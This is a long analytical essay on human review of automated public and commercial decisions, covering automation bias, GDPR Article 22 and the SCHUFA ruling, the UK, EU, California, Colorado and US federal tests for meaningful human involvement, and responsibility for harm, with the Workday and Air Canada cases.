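Green thinks that people can't reliably catch a tool's errors. If so, requiring human review leaves the danger in place while reassuring everybody that someone has dealt with it. Governments then adopt faulty tools that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and when something goes wrong, they can blame the official who used the tool.

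#### Can people do the task?

Much of the evidence supports Green. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. Green also explains why catching errors is so hard. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

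The explanation applies to a forecast of reoffending but not to a missing hospital record, which Calder's officer can discover without predicting anything. Green himself acknowledges a study in which Allegheny County's call workers often resisted faulty scores.

More recent evidence from medicine is also encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of a language model called AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (false statements the model made up) in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most hallucinations, and the combination of cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall. The count may leave out errors that no cardiologist noticed, so the trial may overstate how reliably they caught them. Still, it is evidence against the view that experts can't oversee such a tool at all.

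So "cannot" is too strong where the error is a false statement or a missing fact, provided that reviewers look for it.

#### Does the requirement protect bad tools?

Green supports the second step with cases in which officials used human oversight to defend a tool. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

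Green also criticises a ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to see COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a tool is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than a reminder to use discretion.

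These cases show that governments use oversight as an excuse, but not that they would have dropped the tools without it. A government that can't promise human review might run the tool with no review. Australia did something close to this with home care funding, where assessors could not change the level of ongoing support. Much of the criticism focused on the missing override. If the tool had included one, fewer people might have asked whether anyone had tested its results. That is roughly what Green would predict, but this is only one case.

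Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This would prevent agencies from using a reviewer as a substitute for a good tool. Reviewers would still be needed, because even a carefully tested tool will sometimes lack a crucial fact. Green calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight.

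### What would make oversight work

The EDPS's conditions for oversight draw on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who hold that four conditions are together necessary and sufficient. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, list them as causal power (a way to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (which fatigue or alcohol can take away) and fitting intentions.

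The four conditions help explain why oversight fails. Australia's assessors lacked causal power, and a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds lacks epistemic access. But meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment could choose any category and had the images in front of them, and nothing suggests that they were tired or unwilling, yet they still followed wrong suggestions. Perhaps the suggestions interfered with their epistemic access, but then confirming that this condition is met requires testing how well people catch errors.

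#### Judging before seeing the score

The remedy with the best experimental support is to make people decide before they see the tool's output. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. An organisation that chooses software by staff preference may therefore choose the less safe design.

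Judging a case before seeing the tool's advice also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. It therefore suits tools meant to improve decisions better than tools meant to save time. And it may increase wrongful reversals, since someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against correct advice. A town that tries it should count both these reversals and the tool errors that reviewers miss.

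#### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Many agencies require a written reason or a supervisor's approval to override a tool's result, but only a click to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

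Requiring a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing would remove the difference in effort. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it varied how hard it was to disagree and did not test requiring reviewers to explain agreement. Reviewers could also learn to write "I agree with the score" in every file. A better form would ask the officer to name a fact from Calder's file that the score doesn't include, which he can't do without opening the file.

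Telling people that they are accountable seems to do little. It had no effect on checking in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, and Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference to their performance in a simulator. However, pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

Keeping the extra step for overrides can filter out bad reversals. In the example with 50 wrong results, the reviewer made 77.5 reversals, of which 30 were right. If a second officer checks only those reversals, and confirms 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, the town removes 27 errors and adds 19, leaving 42 wrong results instead of 67.5. But the gain disappears if the extra step discourages the first officer from proposing reversals at all. The town could also send the second officer a random sample of cases where the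 first officer agreed with the tool, so that agreeing isn't a way to avoid scrutiny.

The second officer should judge without knowing the tool's result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in another flight experiment that two-person crews missed as many unannounced events, and followed as many wrong instructions, as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unannounced events.

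#### Fewer cases for each reviewer

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence, but extra time won't necessarily remove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. It would be reasonable to treat adequate time as a minimum requirement without expecting more time to keep improving results.

Checking everything quickly is a poor use of limited time. Faas and colleagues gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or focusing on borderline marks.

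An officer with 200 hours to review 1,000 housing applications can spend 12 minutes on each, or an hour on each of 200. The second plan works only if he picks the right 200. If he picks only applications that scored close to the threshold of 8, he will not see Calder's, which scored 6. He would also need to include files with missing data and a random sample of the rest, and the town would have to accept that nobody has read the other 800.

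#### Checks on the whole system

Some errors show up only when someone compares many records, as when the American hospital tool underrated Black patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this kind of work systemic oversight. It adds a layer called compliance oversight, in which someone such as a hospital's compliance officer can order the developers to retrain a model that breaks the rules.

Checks on whole systems avoid several weaknesses of individual reviewers. An analyst who compares error rates across groups doesn't have to stay alert through hundreds of similar cases, and one correction to the software can fix every future result. The analyst still needs reliable data on outcomes to compare with the scores, and housing authorities often lack it.

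Systemic oversight is also slow. If Calder's town reviews its data once a year, it may not discover until December that the software has been ignoring hospitals outside the town's boundary. By then her flat will have gone to someone else, unless an officer read her letter in the spring.

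## How the law defines meaningful human involvement

Many legal protections against automated decisions apply only when no person takes a real part in the decision. An officer who reads Ruth Calder's letter may save her flat, but if he signs her refusal without reading it, he may leave her worse off than if the software had refused her without his involvement. His signature can stop the rules that would have given her a say from applying.

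Such a signature can take little time. If a town has 1,000 applications to decide, an officer who spends 12 minutes on each needs 200 hours, while one who signs a score every 18 seconds needs five. If the law counts any signature as human involvement, the town can escape its duties with five hours of work. Wilson and colleagues see this incentive in the EU's AI Liability Directive, a since-withdrawn proposal on compensation for harm. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could gain by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining further.

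Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that fully and partly automated decisions carry many similar risks of discrimination, in part because reviewers may use a computer's advice to play down their own responsibility. A law that treats the two kinds of decision differently therefore needs a good test to tell them apart. Some laws test what the reviewer does, and others test how much the tool's output affects the result.

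### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

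There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

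The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. Organisations must also be able to show that they comply with the GDPR's basic principles. This helps people in Calder's position, who cannot see how long an officer spent on their file. The penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

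The difficult word in Article 22 is "solely". Read literally, it would let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee click to approve a decision. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2018 guidelines, saying that an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, however, and the CJEU took a different approach when it applied the article to credit scores.

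### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It scores a person by placing her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as they did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some data that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

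The judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), says that it can. Article 22 has three conditions, and the judges went through them in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its introduction says that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the term is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, and nobody disputed this.
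3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost all cases.

So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the company that produces the score has already made a decision about the applicant.

The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ might have a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know the factors and weights behind the score. SCHUFA would know them but have no duty to explain them. The ruling places that duty on SCHUFA.

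It also means that such scoring is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

#### What the judgment leaves unclear

The CJEU applied the word "solely" to the production of the score, where no person takes part. It did not examine what the bank's employees did, so it did not have to decide how much a loan officer must do before their involvement counts.

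The court also didn't say how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 55. An applicant's low score would count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank, but perhaps not when it sends the same score to the second. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score.

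A refusal rate, like an agreement rate, is imperfect evidence of reliance. A court that looks only at the rate could mistake a careful loan officer's agreement with an accurate score for deference. But that mistake only gives a careful bank some extra duties, while mistaking deference for judgement takes away an applicant's protection, so leaning towards the applicant seems reasonable.

The ruling's effect on an organisation that produces its own scores is less clear. If Calder's town were in the EU, the gap that troubled the judges wouldn't exist, because the town itself would hold her data, calculate her score and send the refusal. Yet the judges' broad definition of a decision would cover her score of 6 if nearly everyone with that score were refused. A court could follow that definition or limit the ruling to cases with a separate scoring company.

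### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the structure of the article. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says the next compromise also preserved the prohibition.

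That compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use. Its recital 38, part of the introduction that helps courts interpret the law, says that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if it could have been made another way. A lender with enough staff to read every application could then argue that it needed to automate every decision. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but a person would look at a case only if the software refused it and the applicant then asked.

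The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks between the institutions can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. White describes several changes to the GDPR but mentions none to Article 22, so the April compromise may still be the best guide to what governments want. For now, the existing Article 22 applies, together with the SCHUFA judgment.

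### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which situations qualify.

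The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions, provided that they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. It keeps firm restrictions on automating decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Calder's score uses health data because it counts emergency visits and predicts mental health stays. Her town would therefore need her explicit consent or a suitable basis in law, unless what her officer does before he signs counts as meaningful involvement.

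The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, says that "human input needs to be meaningful". Wilson and colleagues quote this and complain that researchers and suppliers rarely explain how to achieve it. The Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, written for the old Article 22, is more specific. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, weigh it against all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

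This definition comes close to the five tests for decision support, and an officer who confirms Calder's 6 without opening her file would not meet it. It is less clear about an officer who has full authority on paper but whose manager criticises every override. To find that this officer also falls short, a regulator would have to read "authority" as something an officer can use in practice, which is sensible but not the only possible reading.

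### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include tools that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove these duties, because the Act requires human oversight.

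Article 14 requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

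Article 14 is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, but Skitka and colleagues' experiment with training suggested that making people aware of a bias does little to correct it. The article doesn't specify what share of errors a reviewer should catch, and a developer might claim to comply by putting a warning on the screen. The word "effectively" would at least give a regulator a reason to ask for more than that.

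#### The exemption for tools with little influence

A system on the high-risk list can escape these duties under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- it improves work that a person has already finished
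- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it prepares for an assessment

Developers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption, and must document their reasons. This gives them an incentive to describe a tool as only preparing for a human decision. But a system that profiles people can never qualify, so neither a credit score nor Calder's score would be exempt, even if officers signed the results.

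Tools that summarise are harder to classify. A tool that condenses a family's sixty letters into one page may determine the result if it leaves out the decisive letter. Its work seems preparatory, though, and a developer could argue that it doesn't evaluate anyone. The words "materially influence" should cover such a tool, but somebody would have to test what its summaries omit, and the developer makes the first assessment.

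The AI Act's introduction also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act would probably not cover many simple tools, such as the VI-SPDAT points table or software that divides a yearly income by 26. The GDPR, however, applies to personal data whatever the method of calculation.

#### The delay

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the amending law to 29 June 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, someone turned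 down by a credit tool must rely mainly on Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

### American courts and states

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to develop its own test in the COMPAS ruling that Green criticises. The defendant, Eric Loomis, was convicted in 2013 of two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge expressly relied on his COMPAS assessments when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that relying on them violated his right to due process. The state Supreme Court said there could be a problem if the score were "the determinative factor", but found that the judge had supported the sentence with independent factors.

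The test resembles the CJEU's "determining role", but the two courts used different evidence. The CJEU relied on a finding about what banks normally did with low scores. The Wisconsin court relied on the sentencing judge's own explanation, although people don't always know how far a score has influenced them.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* also objects that a judge can't know how much weight a COMPAS score deserves, because the company that owns COMPAS keeps its method secret. For example, the general risk score takes account of age, and a judge who doesn't know how much age contributed might count it again as an independent factor. Without that information, even a conscientious judge with full authority couldn't use the score properly.

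#### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has written the most precise definition of a reviewer's job. Its rules cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to change the result based on that analysis. From January 2027, businesses without such involvement must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

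A regulator can check whether these conditions are met, for example whether the reviewer had the rest of the file and opened it. The conditions do not cover how well she reads it, so a reviewer could meet all three and still miss most errors, as the experienced radiologists did when the computer's suggestion was wrong.

In September 2026 California also banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. The strength of such a ban depends on how it defines a human decision. If a manager's click were enough, an employer could comply by adding that click, while keeping the same software and making the same dismissals.

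Colorado's test is whether the tool influences the decision. The state's 2024 AI law covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning that their output helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. Legislators replaced that law in 2026, before it took effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, applies when a tool materially influences such a decision. A business therefore can't avoid the law simply by hiring a careful reviewer, because a tool's scores influence careful reviewers too.

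### How Homeland Security classifies its tools

A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 defines US federal agencies' AI as "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a tool must assess the tool's likely effects, train staff, let affected people appeal and let the public comment. The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

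The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, has listed several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact but declared that they aren't. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the department said it did not fully rely on the tools' outputs when it made decisions or acted. Froude, who works for the legal organisation Democracy Forward but writes in a personal capacity, regards the words "principal basis" as a loophole, because an agency can always say that a person made the final call.

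Froude's main example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software scans camera images and alerts border agents to anything it classifies as likely to be a person. DHS says the system "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

Froude seems right that the alert was a principal basis for dispatching the agents, since they would have had no reason to go without it. It is less clear that the alert is a principal basis for an arrest. Once the agents arrive, they can see the person and ask questions, so DHS could say that the arrest rests on what they find. Froude answers that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety. If so, it is enough that the alert was a principal basis for sending them.

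Froude argues more broadly that people can't forget an output once they have seen it, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do. That reasoning would cover too many tools, because an ordinary web search could also make a tool high-impact. The memorandum requires the output to be a *principal* basis, and some outputs are only a minor basis.

A simpler objection to the department's reason is that not relying "fully" on an output shows only that the output wasn't the sole basis for a decision. The memorandum's phrase is "a principal basis", which allows for others, so an agent's own judgement and a computer's alert can both be principal bases for the same action. To take a tool off the list, DHS would need to show that the tool's output played a lesser part, for example by comparing what agents do with and without it.

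### One reviewer under every test

One example shows how far these definitions differ. Suppose a reviewer signs 200 scores an hour. A statistical model produced the scores from personal data, and low scores lead to refusals. The reviewer is allowed to change any result, but sees only a name and a number, and has changed three of the last 10,000. Suppose a colleague with the same job spends 12 minutes on each file, reads all the evidence and often disagrees with the score. The table assumes that both work for an organisation that each law covers.

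| Law | What matters | Does it still protect people if the reviewer signs 200 an hour? | And with the careful colleague? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the decision is solely automated, or the score plays a determining role | Yes | Probably not |
| UK Act | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the use is high-risk | Yes | Yes |
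| California's privacy rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the result | Yes | No |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Whether the tool materially influences the decision | Yes | Yes, if the score still carries weight |
| US federal memorandum | Whether the output is a principal basis for the decision | It should, but the agency classifies the tool | Open to dispute |

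On a fair reading, none of these tests would allow an organisation to avoid the law on automated decisions by using the fast reviewer. The risk is that nobody outside the organisation finds out how she works. Her signature looks the same as her colleague's, and an applicant refused "by our assessment team" has little reason to suspect that this law applies.

The laws' real disagreement is over the careful colleague. In Britain and California, her work can take a decision outside the special rules, on the theory that her judgement protects applicants well enough. This gives organisations a reason to pay for proper review, but it also removes those protections from people she refuses partly because of a bad score. Colorado and the AI Act keep their duties in place however well she works, which is safer for applicants but gives an employer less reason to prefer her to the fast reviewer. The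 AI Act partly makes up for this by also requiring effective oversight, which the fast reviewer couldn't provide because she can't interpret an output properly without anything to compare it with.

A legal minimum review time for each case would not guarantee meaningful involvement, because a reviewer could wait two minutes for the "confirm" button to activate without examining the case. Review time is useful mainly as a warning sign. A regulator would learn more from what the reviewer opened, what she changed and how many deliberately planted errors she caught. Only the organisation has those records, so the law has to require it to keep them and provide them on request.

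## Who answers for a decision shaped by a tool

A complete record of how Ruth Calder's town refused her a flat would show who did what, but it wouldn't settle who must answer for the refusal. People would still have to decide whether anyone involved deserves blame, whether someone owes Calder money, and who has to explain the refusal and put it right.

### Causing, being to blame, being liable and answering

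Suppose Calder spends the winter in her car and ends up in hospital with pneumonia. The developer who connected the town's databases never learned that the nearest hospital was outside the boundary. The manager heard about it at a staff meeting in March and did nothing. The officer signed the refusal in 18 seconds because he had 200 to sign that hour.

Everyone involved in a harmful decision helped to cause the harm. A person is to blame only if they did something wrong without a good excuse, and is liable if the law makes them pay or face some other penalty. Answering for a decision means explaining how it came about and putting it right as far as possible.

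| | Helped to cause the refusal? | To blame? | Probably liable? | Has to explain and repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Only if she should have asked about hospitals | No | By helping the town |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Not personally | Yes, for the town |
| Officer | Yes | A little, if he could have objected to the pace | Not personally | By reopening the file, if he may |
| Town | Yes | Yes, for how it staffed the work | Yes | Yes |

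A person or organisation can have a duty to put a mistake right without being to blame for it. An employer normally has to pay for damage that a careless employee causes at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well. If the manager retires in April, her successor is not to blame for Calder's refusal but still has to correct it. People discussing automated decisions often conclude that nobody has to put a mistake right because nobody is to blame for it, but that doesn't follow.

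### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that go on learning after their makers have sold them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour well enough to control it.
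2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't foresee its behaviour that well.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does as a result of its learning.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility can't close.

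The premise about foresight doesn't apply to many of the tools that courts and welfare offices use. Anyone could have foreseen, without technical knowledge, that Robodebt's averaging would give wrong income figures for people with irregular work. A points table doesn't learn, and most statistical models don't change until someone retrains them. Language models fit the argument better, because even their developers can't predict what a summary will leave out.

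The usual reply challenges the first premise. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground can't foresee which child it will bite, but he controls whether the dog is there. Similarly, a town that uses a model to decide refusals may know from its tests that about 50 in every 1,000 will be wrong. It can't tell which 50, but it has chosen to accept those errors when it could have tested the model for longer or had people read the files. On this view, whoever deploys the tool remains responsible for its mistakes.

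Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. She argues that software can't bear responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed, configured, bought and benefited from it. This doesn't fully answer Matthias, who could agree that software can't be responsible and still deny that any person is. To answer him, she also needs the point about deployment.

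Holding the town responsible for taking a risk also has a limit, because sometimes the risk is reasonable. Suppose the town tested its model carefully, found that it wrongly refused fewer people than the officers had, and set up a quick appeal. Some applicants will still lose flats they should have had, and perhaps nobody will have done anything wrong. So there can be harm that nobody is to blame for, as there already is in medicine. A doctor who prescribes the right drug isn't to blame for a patient's rare reaction, but she still owes the patient an explanation and further treatment. Legislators can also make an organisation liable for harm that it couldn't have foreseen. So Matthias's argument doesn't excuse the town for leaving Calder without an explanation or a remedy.

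### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In most real cases several people did something wrong, and it is hard to say how much each should answer for. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, engineers had relied on software instead of mechanical safety locks, and the manufacturer had tested the machine poorly and dismissed early complaints. These people had control and could have known better. Responsibility for the overdoses was spread among them, whereas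 in Matthias's gap nobody is responsible.

People involved in such a case often point out that somebody else could have prevented the harm. The intake worker could have asked Calder about hospital visits, the manager could have fixed the databases, and the officer could have opened the file. But one person's blame doesn't shrink because others were also at fault. If the manager knew about the missing records and ignored them, she did the same wrong whether two or nine other people also failed to help.

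Sometimes the blame falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the reverse, where the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over the system, while the system and its owners escape blame.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, so the driver carried far more than her share of the blame.

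Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks reviewers of automated decisions are generally in this position, because their employers give them responsibility for decisions but no power over how the system works. He would hold to account the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. He seems right about who should answer first, but reviewers should not be excused altogether. If an officer has 12 minutes for a file and spends them on his phone, he has failed Calder, and no executive made him do it. A reviewer should answer for what he could have done with the time, information and authority he had.

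The three problems call for different remedies. If nobody is to blame, the law can still make the organisation pay. If many people are involved, the organisation can name in advance who is in charge of the data, the threshold and the review. If blame falls on a reviewer, an investigator should look at who set the reviewer's workload before deciding what to do about them.

### Tracking and tracing

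The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven treat such problems as faults to be removed through design. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars and sets two conditions for human control.

The tracking condition requires the system, which includes the staff as well as the software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the result be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that other people may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

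The town has the scheme to house the people in greatest need. To check whether the decisions of the officer who signs 200 scores an hour track that reason, we can change a fact about Calder's need and see whether the result changes. Four more emergency visits should move her up the list. Because the databases lack the hospital's records and the officer doesn't open the file, the result stays the same and tracking fails. If he opened the file and would have acted on the hospital's letter, tracking would succeed in her case even though the score was still wrong.

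His signature doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either. He has never learned which records the score leaves out, so he can't appreciate what he is signing. The manager can, because she heard in March that the hospital's records were missing, so the refusal traces to her. If nobody in the town had understood the tool, the refusal would trace to no one, and the town would have been wrong to use it.

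A process can satisfy tracking or tracing without satisfying both. A manager who knows exactly which needs the score misses and keeps using it satisfies tracing but not tracking. If a vendor supplied a model that responded to every kind of need and then went bankrupt, leaving nobody in the town who understood it, the process would track the right reasons until something went wrong, and nobody could then explain the failure.

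Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system to respond to the *relevant* reasons, but their conditions alone don't decide whose reasons should prevail if the councillors want to house the neediest and the finance office wants to fill flats quickly. A careless institution could also pretend to satisfy tracing by naming an official as responsible for the tool. If that official has no training and no say over the tool, the institution has only created another moral crumple zone.

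### Workday and Air Canada

An institution that wants to avoid responsibility for a decision can say that people made it or that the tool did. Two companies have each tried one of these defences in court.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, and three other applicants later joined him. They allege discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. Workday calls the claims false in *Trust by Design* and says that its AI doesn't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. According to TechTarget's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, Workday also argued in court that customers configure the software themselves and that the company can't force them to decide anything.

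In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains the distinction she drew. Software that applies an employer's criteria by rote is one thing, but Mobley alleged that Workday's was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. As support, he said he had received several rejection emails in the middle of the night. (That is suggestive, but an employer can also schedule emails.)

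*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes Lin's hypothetical example of software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, which the developer knows and the employer doesn't. If the law reached only employers, the employer could say that it never meant to discriminate, and the developer could say that it never employed anyone. But according to the National Law Review, Lin thought that many software vendors don't count as agents, because employers haven't delegated any part of hiring to them. A company whose spreadsheet an employer uses to sort names presumably wouldn't be liable as an agent.

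Lin ruled on further claims on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed one applicant's claim that such tools can screen out ill people through proxies such as medical leave. She held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in a regulated activity, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. She threw out a new race claim and a theory that treated Workday as an employer because the applicants had no permission to add them. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims. No court has yet decided whether the tools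 discriminate.

Workday's defence may be partly true. If an employer sets the software to reject anyone without ten years of unbroken employment, the employer chose a rule that shuts out people who have been seriously ill. But if a model learned by itself to mark down career gaps, the employer may have no way of knowing, and the vendor is better placed to find out and explain it. The employer and the vendor could both be held liable.

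In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When Moffatt took his case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. In February 2024, it ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

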